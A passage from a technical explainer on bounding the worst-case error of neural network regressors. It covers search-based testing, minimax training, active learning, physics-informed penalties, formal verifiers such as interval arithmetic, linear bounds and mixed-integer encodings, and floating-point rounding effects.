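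If f is a solver or simulator without usable derivatives, the tester needs a method that uses only the values of the error, such as DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"). DIRECT evaluates the error at the centre of a box that contains the admissible inputs, splits the box into thirds and evaluates the new centres. It then keeps splitting the boxes that are still large or have large errors at their centres. On the spike, every error is zero until a point lands on the bump, so DIRECT samples an increasingly fine, uniform grid. The first 59,049 evaluations all miss the bump, and the next round of splitting puts two points on it.

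Failed searches can mislead in practice too. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) computed the worst cases of networks that control power grids, and some were about ten times the lower bounds that conventional methods had found. A tester can gauge a search by adding an artificial bump to the network and seeing whether the search finds it, although real flaws may be narrower than the bump.

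A search for the largest relative error needs an absolute floor, just as a tolerance score does, because otherwise the optimiser will usually find inputs where the correct answer is close to zero. The bad inputs it finds can't be used to estimate how often the network fails, because they are not a random sample.

### Training on the worst inputs

The inputs that a search finds can also serve as training data. Bemporad builds a whole training method on this idea, for cases where f can be evaluated at any input. Ordinary training minimises an average error, but his objective is the worst-case error itself:

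minimise over θ: ρ(θ) + max |f(x) − f̂(x; θ)| over all x in X.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and biases, and ρ(θ) is a small penalty that discourages large weights. Statisticians call this approach minimax regression because it minimises a maximum.

The objective is hard to minimise directly because X contains infinitely many inputs, so Bemporad replaces X with a finite set of samples x₁, …, x_N. The maximum also has kinks where one sample takes over from another as the worst, which slows down efficient gradient-based optimisers. He therefore uses a smooth substitute, called log-sum-exp:

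(1/γ) ln Σₖ [exp(γeₖ) + exp(−γeₖ)], where eₖ = f(xₖ) − f̂(xₖ; θ).

Each sample contributes two exponentials so that positive and negative errors both count. As γ grows, the largest exponential dominates the sum and the expression approaches the largest |eₖ|. For errors of 0.5 and 0.1 and γ = 10, the expression equals 0.502.

The approximation is much worse when there are many samples and the errors are small. During training, each sample influences the weights in proportion to sinh(γ|eₖ|), which is close to γ|eₖ| when γ|eₖ| is small. Under a squared-error loss, the influence is also proportional to |eₖ|. Suppose a network has an error of 0.01 on each of 1,000 samples and 0.1 on one more. The worst sample has 1.0 percent of the total influence under squared error, 1.2 percent with γ = 10, and 90 percent with γ = 100. Bemporad uses γ = 10 unless he specifies otherwise, so his loss is nearly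 a squared-error loss for errors well below 0.1.

The complete method is a loop.

1. Choose some initial inputs, at random or on a grid, and compute the correct answers.
2. Train the network on the smooth loss.
3. Search X for the input with the largest error, using DIRECT.
4. Add this input and its correct answer to the training data.
5. Return to step 2, unless the largest error found is below a chosen threshold or the budget has run out.

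The largest error can rise from one round to the next, so at the end Bemporad keeps the network from the round where it was smallest. He also suggests adding a small multiple of the mean squared error to the loss, so that the network doesn't fit the added inputs at the expense of all the others. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) already described such loops, which alternate between finding and removing violations, as a popular way to repair networks.

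#### Error bounds that vary with the input

The loop gives one number, ē, for the whole of X. If the network is accurate almost everywhere but poor in a small region, ē is much larger than the error at most inputs. Bemporad therefore trains a second network, ε(x), whose output is always positive. Training aims to make ε(x) as small as possible while keeping it at least as large as the first network's error at the sampled inputs.

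Between the samples, the error may still exceed ε(x). Another search finds the largest ratio of the two,

κ = max |f(x) − f̂(x)| / ε(x) over all x in X,

and the final bound at input x is κε(x) or ē, whichever is smaller. If ε(x) = 0.02 at some input, κ = 1.5 and ē = 0.1, the error there is at most 0.03, provided both searches found the true maximum.

The factor κ works like the stretching factor in conformal prediction, but conformal prediction computes that factor from a sample and allows a certain share of misses. Bemporad also fits separate envelopes for predictions that are too high and too low, which helps when the network mostly errs in one direction.

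### What the experiments found

#### A two-dimensional Gaussian

Bemporad's first test function in two dimensions is a bell-shaped hill of height 1 on the unit square, f(x) = exp(−30[(x₁ − 0.5)² + (x₂ − 0.5)²]). He trained a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units on 100 initial inputs and added 50 more. The run took 114 seconds, only 8 of them for the searches. He observes that minimising the largest error does not minimise the mean squared error.

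Fitting a straight line to x² on [0,1] shows that reducing the largest error can raise the root mean square error. The line x − 1/6 has the lowest possible root mean square error, 0.075, and its largest error is 0.167. The line x − 1/8 reduces the largest error by 25 percent to 0.125, the lowest that any line can achieve, but raises the root mean square error by 15 percent to 0.085.

Minimax training can reduce accuracy much more when the model is too simple to fit every point. Suppose 99 correct answers are 0, one is 1, and the model can only return a constant. Least squares gives 0.01, which is off by only 0.01 on 99 of the 100 points, while minimax regression gives 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on all of them. If predictions within 0.05 count as correct, accuracy drops from 99 percent to zero. This drop would be especially hard to justify if the single 1 were a faulty reference answer, so minimax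 training suits exact reference functions better than noisy measurements.

#### A pendulum

In another experiment, a network predicts a pendulum's angle and angular velocity a tenth of a second ahead from its current state and the applied torque. Bemporad started with 100 inputs and added 50. He reports error bounds of 0.0810 radians for the angle (a maximum relative error of 2.82 percent) and 2.6368 radians per second for the velocity (5.67 percent).

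He doesn't define "relative", but it can't mean the error divided by each correct answer. Dividing the bounds by the percentages gives 2.87 radians and 46.5 radians per second, so each percentage appears to use one fixed scale, perhaps the largest value of the quantity. A bound on this scaled error allows large percentage errors when the correct value is small, such as 264 percent when the correct velocity is 1 radian per second. So the 5.67 percent can't be compared with a 5 percent tolerance on the pointwise relative error.

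#### Control laws

Model predictive control chooses each control action by solving an optimisation problem over several future steps. If a network replaces this calculation, the designer can treat the network's error as a disturbance. If the controller withstands disturbances up to a certain size, the designer only has to check that the network's worst-case error is below that size.

Bemporad tested this on a controller with four inputs: two state variables, a target and the previous control action. He started with 1,000 training points and added another 1,000. For comparison, he trained the same kind of network on 100,000 random points without the search, once with each loss.

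| Training | Largest error found | Root mean square error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp loss, 1,000 inputs added by search | 0.065 | 0.017 | 2,233 s |
| Log-sum-exp loss, random inputs only | 0.398 | 0.023 | 79 s |
| Squared-error loss, random inputs only | 0.399 | 0.025 | 70 s |

The controller may change its action by at most 0.5 per step, so an error of 0.4 is serious. Adding inputs by search reduced the largest error to about a sixth of its original value, but changing the loss alone made almost no difference, possibly because γ was low. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the added inputs, which make up half the final training set. A run that combined the search with a squared-error loss would show whether this is right, but Bemporad doesn't report one.

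The average error also fell in this experiment, which is odd because training on squared error should give the lowest root mean square error of the three networks if all were equally well trained and tested on the same inputs. The searched network had about thirty times as much training time, so the comparison doesn't show that minimax training can lower the largest error without raising the average error.

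He also built known facts about control laws into the network. In a smaller, two-input test, the correct answer has a simple formula wherever none of the controller's limits are active. The network blends this formula with its own output, so the error is close to zero in that region. The control networks also clamp their output to the permitted range. This gives a crude proven error bound without any search, because two numbers in the same range can't differ by more than its width. For the network with the spike, clamping the output to [1,2] lowers the worst error from 1 to about 0.7.

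### Whether the bound is guaranteed

Bemporad presents ē as a guaranteed bound, provided that the search finds the true maximum. If the search misses it, the guarantee no longer holds. Imperfect training makes the network worse but doesn't invalidate the bound. On the PyPI page for *MaxFit*, the method's software, he attaches the same condition to the envelopes.

His Proposition 3 covers imperfect searches. It assumes that neither the network nor the reference function is infinitely steep. Then for any slack δ > 0, there is a number of iterations T after which

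worst-case error ≤ largest error found + δ.

The proof relies on DIRECT eventually placing a point as close as desired to every input. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the error, then once a point lies within δ/K of the input with the largest error, the error at that point is within δ of the maximum.

The proposition doesn't give a value for T, which can be very large. The Gaussian's steepest slope is about 4.7. If the network is no steeper, K is at most 9.4, and an even grid needs about 440,000 points to guarantee a slack of 0.01. Bemporad limited each search to 2,000 evaluations, which, if spread evenly, would cover fewer than seven values per input for the controller with four inputs. DIRECT concentrates on promising regions and may well have found the true maximum, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that it did. The reported bounds are therefore the largest errors found by a good search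 and haven't been proven.

Keeping the best network from many rounds makes this problem worse. If the search misses the worst input in one round, that round's network looks better than it is, and Bemporad's rule is more likely to select it. With 1,000 rounds to choose from, this could easily happen. Searching the selected network again, with a much larger budget and a different optimiser, would make the reported maximum error more believable but wouldn't prove that no input has a larger error.

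A known Lipschitz constant for the error would turn the search result into a proven bound, as it does for a grid of test points. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies algorithms that return both the best value found and a certificate ξ, an upper bound on the gap between that value and the true maximum. For a regressor, the worst-case error is then at most the largest error found plus ξ. Any valid constant works, and the smallest is rarely known exactly in practice, but a looser constant requires more evaluations to reach the same ξ. A tester can calculate a constant for the network from its weights, but one for the reference function f has to come from a formula or physical knowledge. If f is a simulator with no known Lipschitz constant, no number of evaluations can prove a bound.

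Bemporad acknowledges that the guarantee depends critically on the optimiser and that global optimisation scales poorly with the number of inputs. He expects this to limit the method to small problems unless someone develops an optimiser for the specific problem being solved.

### Other ways to reduce large errors

#### Adding hard inputs without knowing the answers

Bemporad's search needs the correct answer at every input it tries. In the control experiment, 1,000 rounds of up to 2,000 evaluations each could require 2 million correct answers. This is practical when each answer comes from a small optimisation problem that takes a fraction of a millisecond to solve, but a simulator that takes one second per answer would need about 23 days.

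Active learning avoids most of this computation by guessing where the errors are large. Musekamp, Kalimuthu and colleagues tested it in *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers* (2024) on networks that replace solvers for partial differential equations, such as those for fluid flow. In one family of methods, several networks predict the result for each candidate input, and the solver runs only on inputs chosen by how much the networks disagree. Kang and colleagues also used disagreement between networks to find faults in their interatomic potentials.

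Always choosing the inputs with the most disagreement tends to select many similar inputs. One of the best methods in the comparison instead draws inputs at random, with probability proportional to the disagreement raised to a power m. This is ordinary random sampling when m = 0, and it selects only the top candidates when m is very large.

Compared with random sampling, active learning reduced the average error by up to 71 percent and significantly reduced the worst errors. So adding hard inputs need not raise the average error, at least when the network has enough capacity to learn them and data from the solver is limited. The method can fail when all the networks give the same wrong answer. Musekamp and colleagues also measured errors on random test inputs, so the worst errors they report are only the largest they observed.

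#### Widening the training domain

In the neural networks for power grids that Venzke and colleagues studied, the worst predictions lay at the boundary of the training domain, where a network has training data on only one side. Training on a larger domain than the network will be used on moves this boundary away from the admissible inputs, which lowered the computed worst-case errors. This takes little extra effort if f has sensible values outside X, but it can't remove a spike in the interior.

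#### Penalising violations of known equations

When the correct answer must satisfy known equations, a network's output can be checked against them at any input without computing that answer, and the training loss can penalize violations. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) used such a penalty to train networks that predict the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand on a grid. They had correct answers for 20,000 training and test inputs, and applied the penalty at 50,000 more inputs without computing the answers.

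They compared ordinary training with several penalties and computed the worst cases by exact optimisation instead of a search. The table shows two of the penalties on two of their three grids. The last column gives the largest gap between predicted and correct output, as a percentage of the generator's range. It can exceed 100 percent because the network's output can lie far outside that range.

| Grid and training | Mean absolute error | Worst violation of a generator limit | Worst error in an output |
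|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes, ordinary | 0.68% | 572 MW | 542% |
| 118 nodes, squared penalty on generator limits | 0.69% | 209 MW | 382% |
| 118 nodes, penalty on all optimality conditions | 1.24% | 209 MW | 306% |
| 162 nodes, ordinary | 3.48% | 1,725 MW | 788% |
| 162 nodes, squared penalty on generator limits | 3.43% | 792 MW | 838% |
| 162 nodes, penalty on all optimality conditions | 3.11% | 696 MW | 482% |

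The effect on mean error varied a great deal. On the smaller grid, penalising all the conditions nearly doubled the mean error, while the squared penalty cut the limit violations just as much and barely raised the mean error. On the larger grid, both penalties slightly lowered the mean error. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis chose the weight of each penalty to minimise the worst limit violation and tried only a few values, so a better compromise may exist. Training with the equations took almost three times as long.

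On the larger grid, the squared penalty more than halved the worst limit violation but increased the worst error in the output. An output can respect every generator limit and still be far from the correct answer. Penalising all the optimality conditions reduced the worst output error on all three grids, probably because only the correct answer satisfies all of them.

#### Training against a computed bound

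Training can also penalise an upper bound on the worst-case error instead of the errors at particular inputs. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) described an early version in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*. It aimed for both good average performance and small worst-case violations, but needed a computationally demanding optimisation at every training step. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) replaced this optimisation with a bound that is faster to compute but looser. They tested it on grids with 57 to 793 nodes, using the full nonlinear equations for alternating current.

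For networks that predict generator settings, the penalty left measured cost optimality unchanged on all four grids and lowered the proven bound on violations of the generators' power limits by 45 to 89 percent. For networks that predict the voltage at every node, its effect on average performance was mixed. Cost optimality fell from 97.8 to 95.8 percent on the 300-node grid but rose from 97.4 to 98.8 percent on the 793-node grid. On the 793-node grid, the largest, the networks' score for matching the reactive power demand of individual loads fell from 81.7 to 72.0 percent. Training the voltage networks took 12 to 42 percent longer with the penalty.

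These bounds cap how much a network's output can violate operating limits, not how far it can be from the correct answer. Giraud and colleagues also had to stop some of the calculations before they converged, so the bounds for several networks trained without the penalty are very loose. A lower proven bound can therefore mean that the network's worst violations are smaller, that the proof is tighter, or both.

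## Proving a bound for every admissible input

Proving that no admissible input has an error above E requires an argument that covers every admissible input, including untested ones. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula whose weights and biases determine its output for any input. Programs called verifiers construct such arguments, but they require a precisely stated claim.

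### Specifying the claim

A worst-case claim needs a set X, a reference function f and a measure of error. Most verifiers require X to be either a box, which gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit, or a region defined by linear inequalities.

A careless choice of X can make any useful claim false. For example, suppose a ReLU network is trained to invert matrices, and X contains every invertible matrix with entries between −10 and 10. Some of these matrices are almost singular, so their condition numbers and inverses can be arbitrarily large. The network's output on X, however, never exceeds some size B. If the true inverse has size S, the relative error is at least 1 − B/S, which approaches 100 percent as S grows. Therefore, no ReLU network can have a worst-case relative error below 100 percent on this set.

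A useful claim about matrix inversion has to cap the condition number, which is consistent with Charton's finding that his network failed mostly on matrices with large condition numbers. Restricting X to a box can impose this cap. For example, if X contains only the 5×5 matrices whose entries are all within 0.1 of the identity's, their L2 distance from the identity is at most √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.5, so their singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and their condition numbers are at most 3.

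The verifier also needs f in a form it can handle. It can subtract a linear f from the network's output, or enclose a smooth curve between straight lines. For example, the earlier network approximates x² on [0,1] by two segments and returns x/2 on [0, 0.5]. The curve x² lies on or above its tangent at x = 0.25, which is the line x/2 − 1/16, so the network is at most 1/16 too high there. The tangent at x = 0.75 gives the same limit on [0.5, 1]. The network is never too low, because its segments join points on a curve that bends upwards. This proves a bound of 1/16, which is exactly the worst-case absolute error.

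If f is the solution of an optimisation problem, the verifier can include the conditions that define the optimum, as Venzke and colleagues do for power grids. But if f is a simulator that people can run and can't describe mathematically, the verifier has no description of f to check the network against.

Relative error involves a division, which verifiers can avoid. Where f is positive, a relative error of at most τ means that

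(1 − τ) f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + τ) f(x),

and the verifier can check the two inequalities separately. If f can reach zero, the claim needs an absolute floor or a mixed tolerance, as an accuracy score does.

No proof can bound a network's error when the truth is known only through noisy data. For example, someone who predicts crop yields from the weather has measurements from certain fields in certain years, and these don't determine the true yield for other weather. A verifier can still prove facts about the network alone. It can show that the predictions stay between 0 and 12 tonnes per hectare, or that a millimetre of rain never changes them by more than a stated amount.

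### Using a governing equation

An equation that the correct answer must satisfy can help with proofs as well as with training. In matrix inversion, for example, the earlier check of PM against the identity matrix doesn't need the true inverse of M. If PM − I has an operator norm of at most 0.05, meaning it multiplies the length of any vector by at most 0.05, then the relative error of the predicted inverse P is at most 5 percent in the same norm.

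The same idea applies to physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation. The residual measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at a given input. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) prove bounds on the residual over the whole domain with a method called ∂-CROWN. They tested it on four published types of network, each with two inputs (time and position).

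| Equation | Largest squared residual in 10,000 samples | In 1,000,000 samples | Proven bound | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

For the diffusion–sorption network, the largest residual among 10,000 samples is tiny, but the largest among a million is about 19,000 times as large. The proof shows that this larger value is within about 1 percent of the true maximum. The Burgers result is less precise because the proven bound is nearly six times the observed maximum, and the true maximum could be anywhere between them.

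Eiras and colleagues also prove a bound on the true error of the Burgers network at time zero, where the correct answer is known to be −sin(πx). The proof took two minutes and bounds the worst-case error at 0.0016, compared with a largest observed error of 0.0013.

At later times, a bound on the residual doesn't by itself bound the error. The equations u′ = 1 − u and u′ = u − 1, with u(0) = 1, both have the constant solution u = 1. Suppose a network has the correct starting value and a residual of at most 0.01 for all t from 0 to 10. For the first equation, its error can't exceed 0.01, because deviations from 1 die out. For the second, deviations grow, and the function 1 + 0.01(eᵗ − 1) has a residual of exactly 0.01 throughout but an error of about 220 at t = 10.

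Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee about the solution error, although they found that it correlated with the residual for the Burgers equation. Such a guarantee would also need a theorem limiting how much the equation can amplify a residual. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) explain what this theorem has to assume. The equation must have a unique solution, since otherwise a network could satisfy it perfectly and still be wrong. Small residuals at the training points are not enough either. Their counterexample is a sequence of functions that are zero at every training point but rise to 1 between them, with ever steeper sides. A single bound on all the networks' Lipschitz constants rules this out. With that bound, the networks converge to the true solution as the residual shrinks to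 zero.

That result concerns a sequence of networks, but a claim about one trained network needs explicit numbers. Several methods provide them for particular kinds of equation:

- Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, cover most linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones, and first-order linear partial differential equations.
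- Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, apply their bound to four equations, including the heat equation and the Navier–Stokes equation for fluid flow.
- Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, compute the error relative to a conventional solution on a mesh, then add a bound on the mesh solution's own error. They make this last step fully computable for a class of one-dimensional equations.
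- *Learn and Verify* (2026) trains one network to stay below the true solution and another to stay above it. A verifier then checks that both satisfy the inequalities that guarantee this.

### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

The simplest method is the earlier one of testing a grid and using a Lipschitz constant to limit the error between the grid points. Scale each of the d inputs to run from 0 to 1, divide the box into cells of width h and test the centre of each. No input is further than h√d/2 from a tested one. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the error, then

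worst-case error ≤ observed maximum + K·h·√d/2.

With K = 10 and a slack of 0.05, the grid spacing h has to be 0.01/√d. The grid then needs about 20,000 points for two inputs and 2 × 10¹⁴ for six. At a million points per second, evaluating the six-dimensional grid would take about seven years, and every point also needs a reference answer.

Adding a Lipschitz constant for the network to one for f always gives a valid K. For a ReLU network, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is such a constant, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. This product is often much larger than the network's steepest slope. For the network with the spike, the product is about 980,000, while the steepest slope is about 200,000.

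Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that power iteration, the common method for computing the spectral norm, approaches it from below. If it stops early, the resulting constant is too small and the proof is invalid. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early still gives a valid bound.

### Interval arithmetic

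Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. It starts from the input ranges and works forwards, using the rules set out in *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026). The upper limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight. The lower limit is calculated the opposite way. A ReLU then changes any negative limit to zero.

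The bump in the earlier example is

200,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2ReLU(x − 0.300005) + ReLU(x − 0.30001)].

For x between 0 and 1, each ReLU returns a value between 0 and about 0.7. Setting the first and third ReLUs to 0.7 and the second to 0 gives an upper limit of 280,000 for the bump, and the opposite values give a lower limit of −280,000. These limits are correct but too wide to be useful.

The bound is wide because interval arithmetic treats the three terms as independent, although all three depend on the same x. For the same reason, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x when x is between 0 and 1. Splitting the inputs into short pieces and bounding each separately tightens the bound, but the spike requires many pieces. To the right of x = 0.30001 the bump is exactly zero, yet it takes about 280,000 equal pieces to bring the interval bound there down to 1.

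Interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds when the terms cancel less. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) uses 10,000 subintervals to tightly enclose the residual of a physics-informed network for a problem whose exact solution is sin(πx). The residual stays within about 0.03 of zero over most of the range and rises steeply at both ends. Dense sampling would suggest the same pattern, but the interval calculation also rules out larger values between the samples.

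### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, so that terms can cancel. LeCates and Wu (2026) describe the usual procedure in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

1. Use interval arithmetic to find a range [l, u] for the number z that enters each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU just returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. A unit whose range includes both signs is called unstable.
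2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the ends of the graph. The lower line is αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.
3. Work backwards from the output and replace each unstable unit with one of its lines. For an upper bound, use the upper line where the unit has a positive weight and the lower line where it has a negative one.
4. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never lies below the network's output. Its maximum over the box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute.

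For the bump on [0,1], the upper lines of the first and third units are 0.7x and 0.69999x. The second has a negative weight, so it gets a lower line. The upper bound is

200,000 × [0.7x − 2α(x − 0.300005) + 0.69999x].

With α = 1, its maximum is about 120,000. The best slope is about 0.7, which lowers the maximum to 84,000. A widely used method called α-CROWN is based on optimising the slopes in this way, but here the resulting bound is still far too loose to be useful.

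The remedy is to split the inputs at the middle kink, x = 0.300005. To the left, the second and third units return zero, and the upper line for the first rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.000005 at the split. Multiplying by 200,000 gives a maximum of 1. To the right, the first two units are active and only the third is unstable. The upper bound there falls from 1 at the split to 0 at x = 1. The lower bound is 0 on both sides, so a single split is enough to prove that the bump lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound is exact because the network reaches 1 at the split.

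Splitting at all three kinks makes the network linear on each piece, where linear bounds are exact, as Boetius and colleagues note. But plain interval bounds are still ±280,000 on the piece from 0.30001 to 1, because interval arithmetic doesn't cancel the three terms.

A person could do this proof by hand. Each hidden unit has a kink where its ReLU switches on, and the weights and biases determine where that is. Between kinks, the network and f are both linear, so the error is linear too, and the largest error must be at a kink or at an end of the range. Computing the error at 0, 0.3, 0.300005, 0.30001 and 1 proves that the worst-case error is 1.

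Linear bounds have a similar advantage on real networks. Eiras and colleagues gave each method 150 seconds to bound the size of the Burgers network's error at time zero. Interval arithmetic gave a bound of 0.064 and linear bounds gave 0.0016, although the interval method had time to process ten times as many pieces.

### Exact encoding and branch and bound

Instead of approximating a ReLU, a verifier can describe it exactly with linear inequalities and a switch s that is either 0 or 1. If z is the input, y the output and [l, u] the range of z, the conditions that Venzke and colleagues use are

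- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. With s = 0, the condition y ≤ u·s becomes y ≤ 0, so y is zero and z can't be positive. If the claim is also linear, writing these conditions for every ReLU turns the search for the largest error into a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose solvers can handle. The ranges must include every value that z can take for inputs in X, but narrower ranges make the solver faster.

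The bump needs three switches, which have eight combinations. Only four are possible, because x can't be both above 0.30001 and below 0.3. A solver uses branch and bound to avoid listing all the combinations. It first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. This gives an upper bound of about 84,000, the same as the best linear bounds. The solver then fixes one switch at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other, and bounds each branch separately. If it branches on the middle unit's switch first, both branches have a bound of 1, and the solver finds an input that reaches it, so the search ends.

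Specialised verifiers combine the same kind of branching with linear bounds. They usually check whether a given condition holds, such as the error staying below 0.1 throughout X. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm. It bounds the whole problem, and if the bound isn't good enough, it chooses a ReLU and splits the problem into one case where the ReLU is on and one where it is off. It discards any case it can prove and keeps splitting the others. To find the worst-case error, a user can repeat the check with different thresholds, halving the range of possible values each time. Ten checks narrow a range of 0.5 to 2 to a width of about 0.0015.

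Bounds usually improve with each split, so Ren and colleagues split several ReLUs at once. This cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 image-classification problems. The basic difficulty remains that n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

A mixed-integer solver that runs out of time still returns a valid upper bound on the worst-case error. The true value lies between the largest error the solver has found and this bound, so the result is exact when the gap between them is zero.

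The result is exact only for the network in the encoding, however. To save time, Venzke and colleagues remove the switch of any unit that is always on, or always off, across the training and test data. That is an observation about a sample, not a proof about X. One could build the same bump with a second-layer unit,

ReLU(1 − 200,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.300005) + ReLU(0.300005 − x)]),

which is off everywhere except on the bump. If the data miss the bump, as a random sample of 10,000 usually would, the shortcut fixes this unit as off, and the solver reports a worst-case error of zero. The shortcut is safe only if interval arithmetic or another proof shows that the unit can't switch anywhere in X.

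### Sound, complete, loose and tight

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. For a regressor, this means the proven bound is never below the worst-case error. Interval arithmetic, linear bounds and the exact encoding are sound in exact arithmetic, but the encoding is no longer sound with the shortcut above.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every claim of the kind it accepts. Branch and bound over the ReLUs is complete when the claim is linear, because splitting eventually makes every case linear. Interval arithmetic without splitting is incomplete. For example, it can't prove that the spike's error stays below 2, although this is true.

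A bound is tight if it is close to the true worst-case error and loose if it is far above it. A loose bound is still valid and may be enough. If a controller can tolerate an error of 0.5, a proven bound of 0.4 shows that the network is accurate enough, even if its worst-case error is 0.05. But if the proven bound is 0.6, the user can't tell whether the network's error can exceed 0.5 or the bound is too loose. An observed maximum close to 0.6 would indicate that the network exceeds the tolerance. One close to 0.05 would make it worth running the verifier for longer to look for a tighter bound.

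### How hard the problem is

No known method can quickly decide every claim about ReLU networks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties. They show how a network can represent 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every one of a set of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

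Each variable becomes an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The clause "A or B or C" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 would be a way to cheat, so the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive in between. Take 1, subtract the shortfall of each clause and subtract these penalties. The output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding the largest output of any ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Bounding a regressor's error is at least as hard, because the reference function could be a constant.

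This result is about the hardest networks, and some large networks are much easier to verify. Tool developers have compared their verifiers at the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) since 2020. LeCates and Wu report that the top two tools in the past two competitions, α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both rely on α-CROWN. Manino and colleagues, citing the competition's results, say that the best verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, but that going beyond a few million remains a challenge.

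The million-neuron figure is for robustness, which usually means that small changes to one particular input don't change the predicted class. Under such small changes, most units stay on or stay off, so few need splitting. A worst-case error claim covers all of X, where far more units can switch. The Burgers network has only 160 hidden units, and bounding its residual over the whole domain took three days. Part of that time is due to the derivatives in the residual, but the example shows that the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how long a proof will take.

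### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round after almost every operation. Manino and colleagues give an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which mathematically never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

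The effect on the network with the spike is much larger. At x = 1 the three terms of the bump are about 140,000, −280,000 and 140,000, which should cancel exactly. But 32-bit numbers near 140,000 are 1/64 apart, and those near 280,000 are 1/32 apart. If the computer rounds after each operation and adds the terms in this order, the bump comes to −0.03125 instead of 0, and the network returns 1.96875 instead of 2. So a proof that the error is zero for every x above 0.30001 is correct for real numbers but doesn't apply to the program.

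*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) analyses how rounding errors build up. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, the combined error factor from n operations differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu), provided nu < 1. For 1,000 operations, this bound is about 0.006 percent with 32-bit numbers (u ≈ 0.00000006) but 95 percent with standard 16-bit numbers (u ≈ 0.000488).

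These limits are pessimistic, because rounding errors tend to cancel. Beuzeville and colleagues use a model in which the errors average zero, which replaces n with roughly √n. The 16-bit limit then drops to about 5 percent and holds with a probability of at least 98 percent. This probabilistic limit is useful for choosing a number format, but it can't support a worst-case claim. When large terms cancel, as in the spike, the relative error of the final output can also be far larger than any of these figures.

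#### Proofs that allow for rounding

Rounding matters both in the network's program and in the verifier's own calculations. Interval arithmetic can account for the verifier's rounding by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, which is called outward rounding. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* does this for its residual bound, but many leading tools do not. LeCates and Wu say that their verifier, like other state-of-the-art ones, is sound only "modulo floating-point rounding".

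Murray investigated the effect of inexact arithmetic in the network, using image classifiers and a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier has a formal proof of correctness and computes in exact arithmetic, but its guarantee depends on the network doing so too. Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary networks he tested, though only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less. He found none at the sizes of change that people normally certify.

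He then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer, so that the two would cancel in exact arithmetic, much like the terms of the spike. The altered network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. For the altered network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a user who receives a network from someone else can't rule them out without checking.

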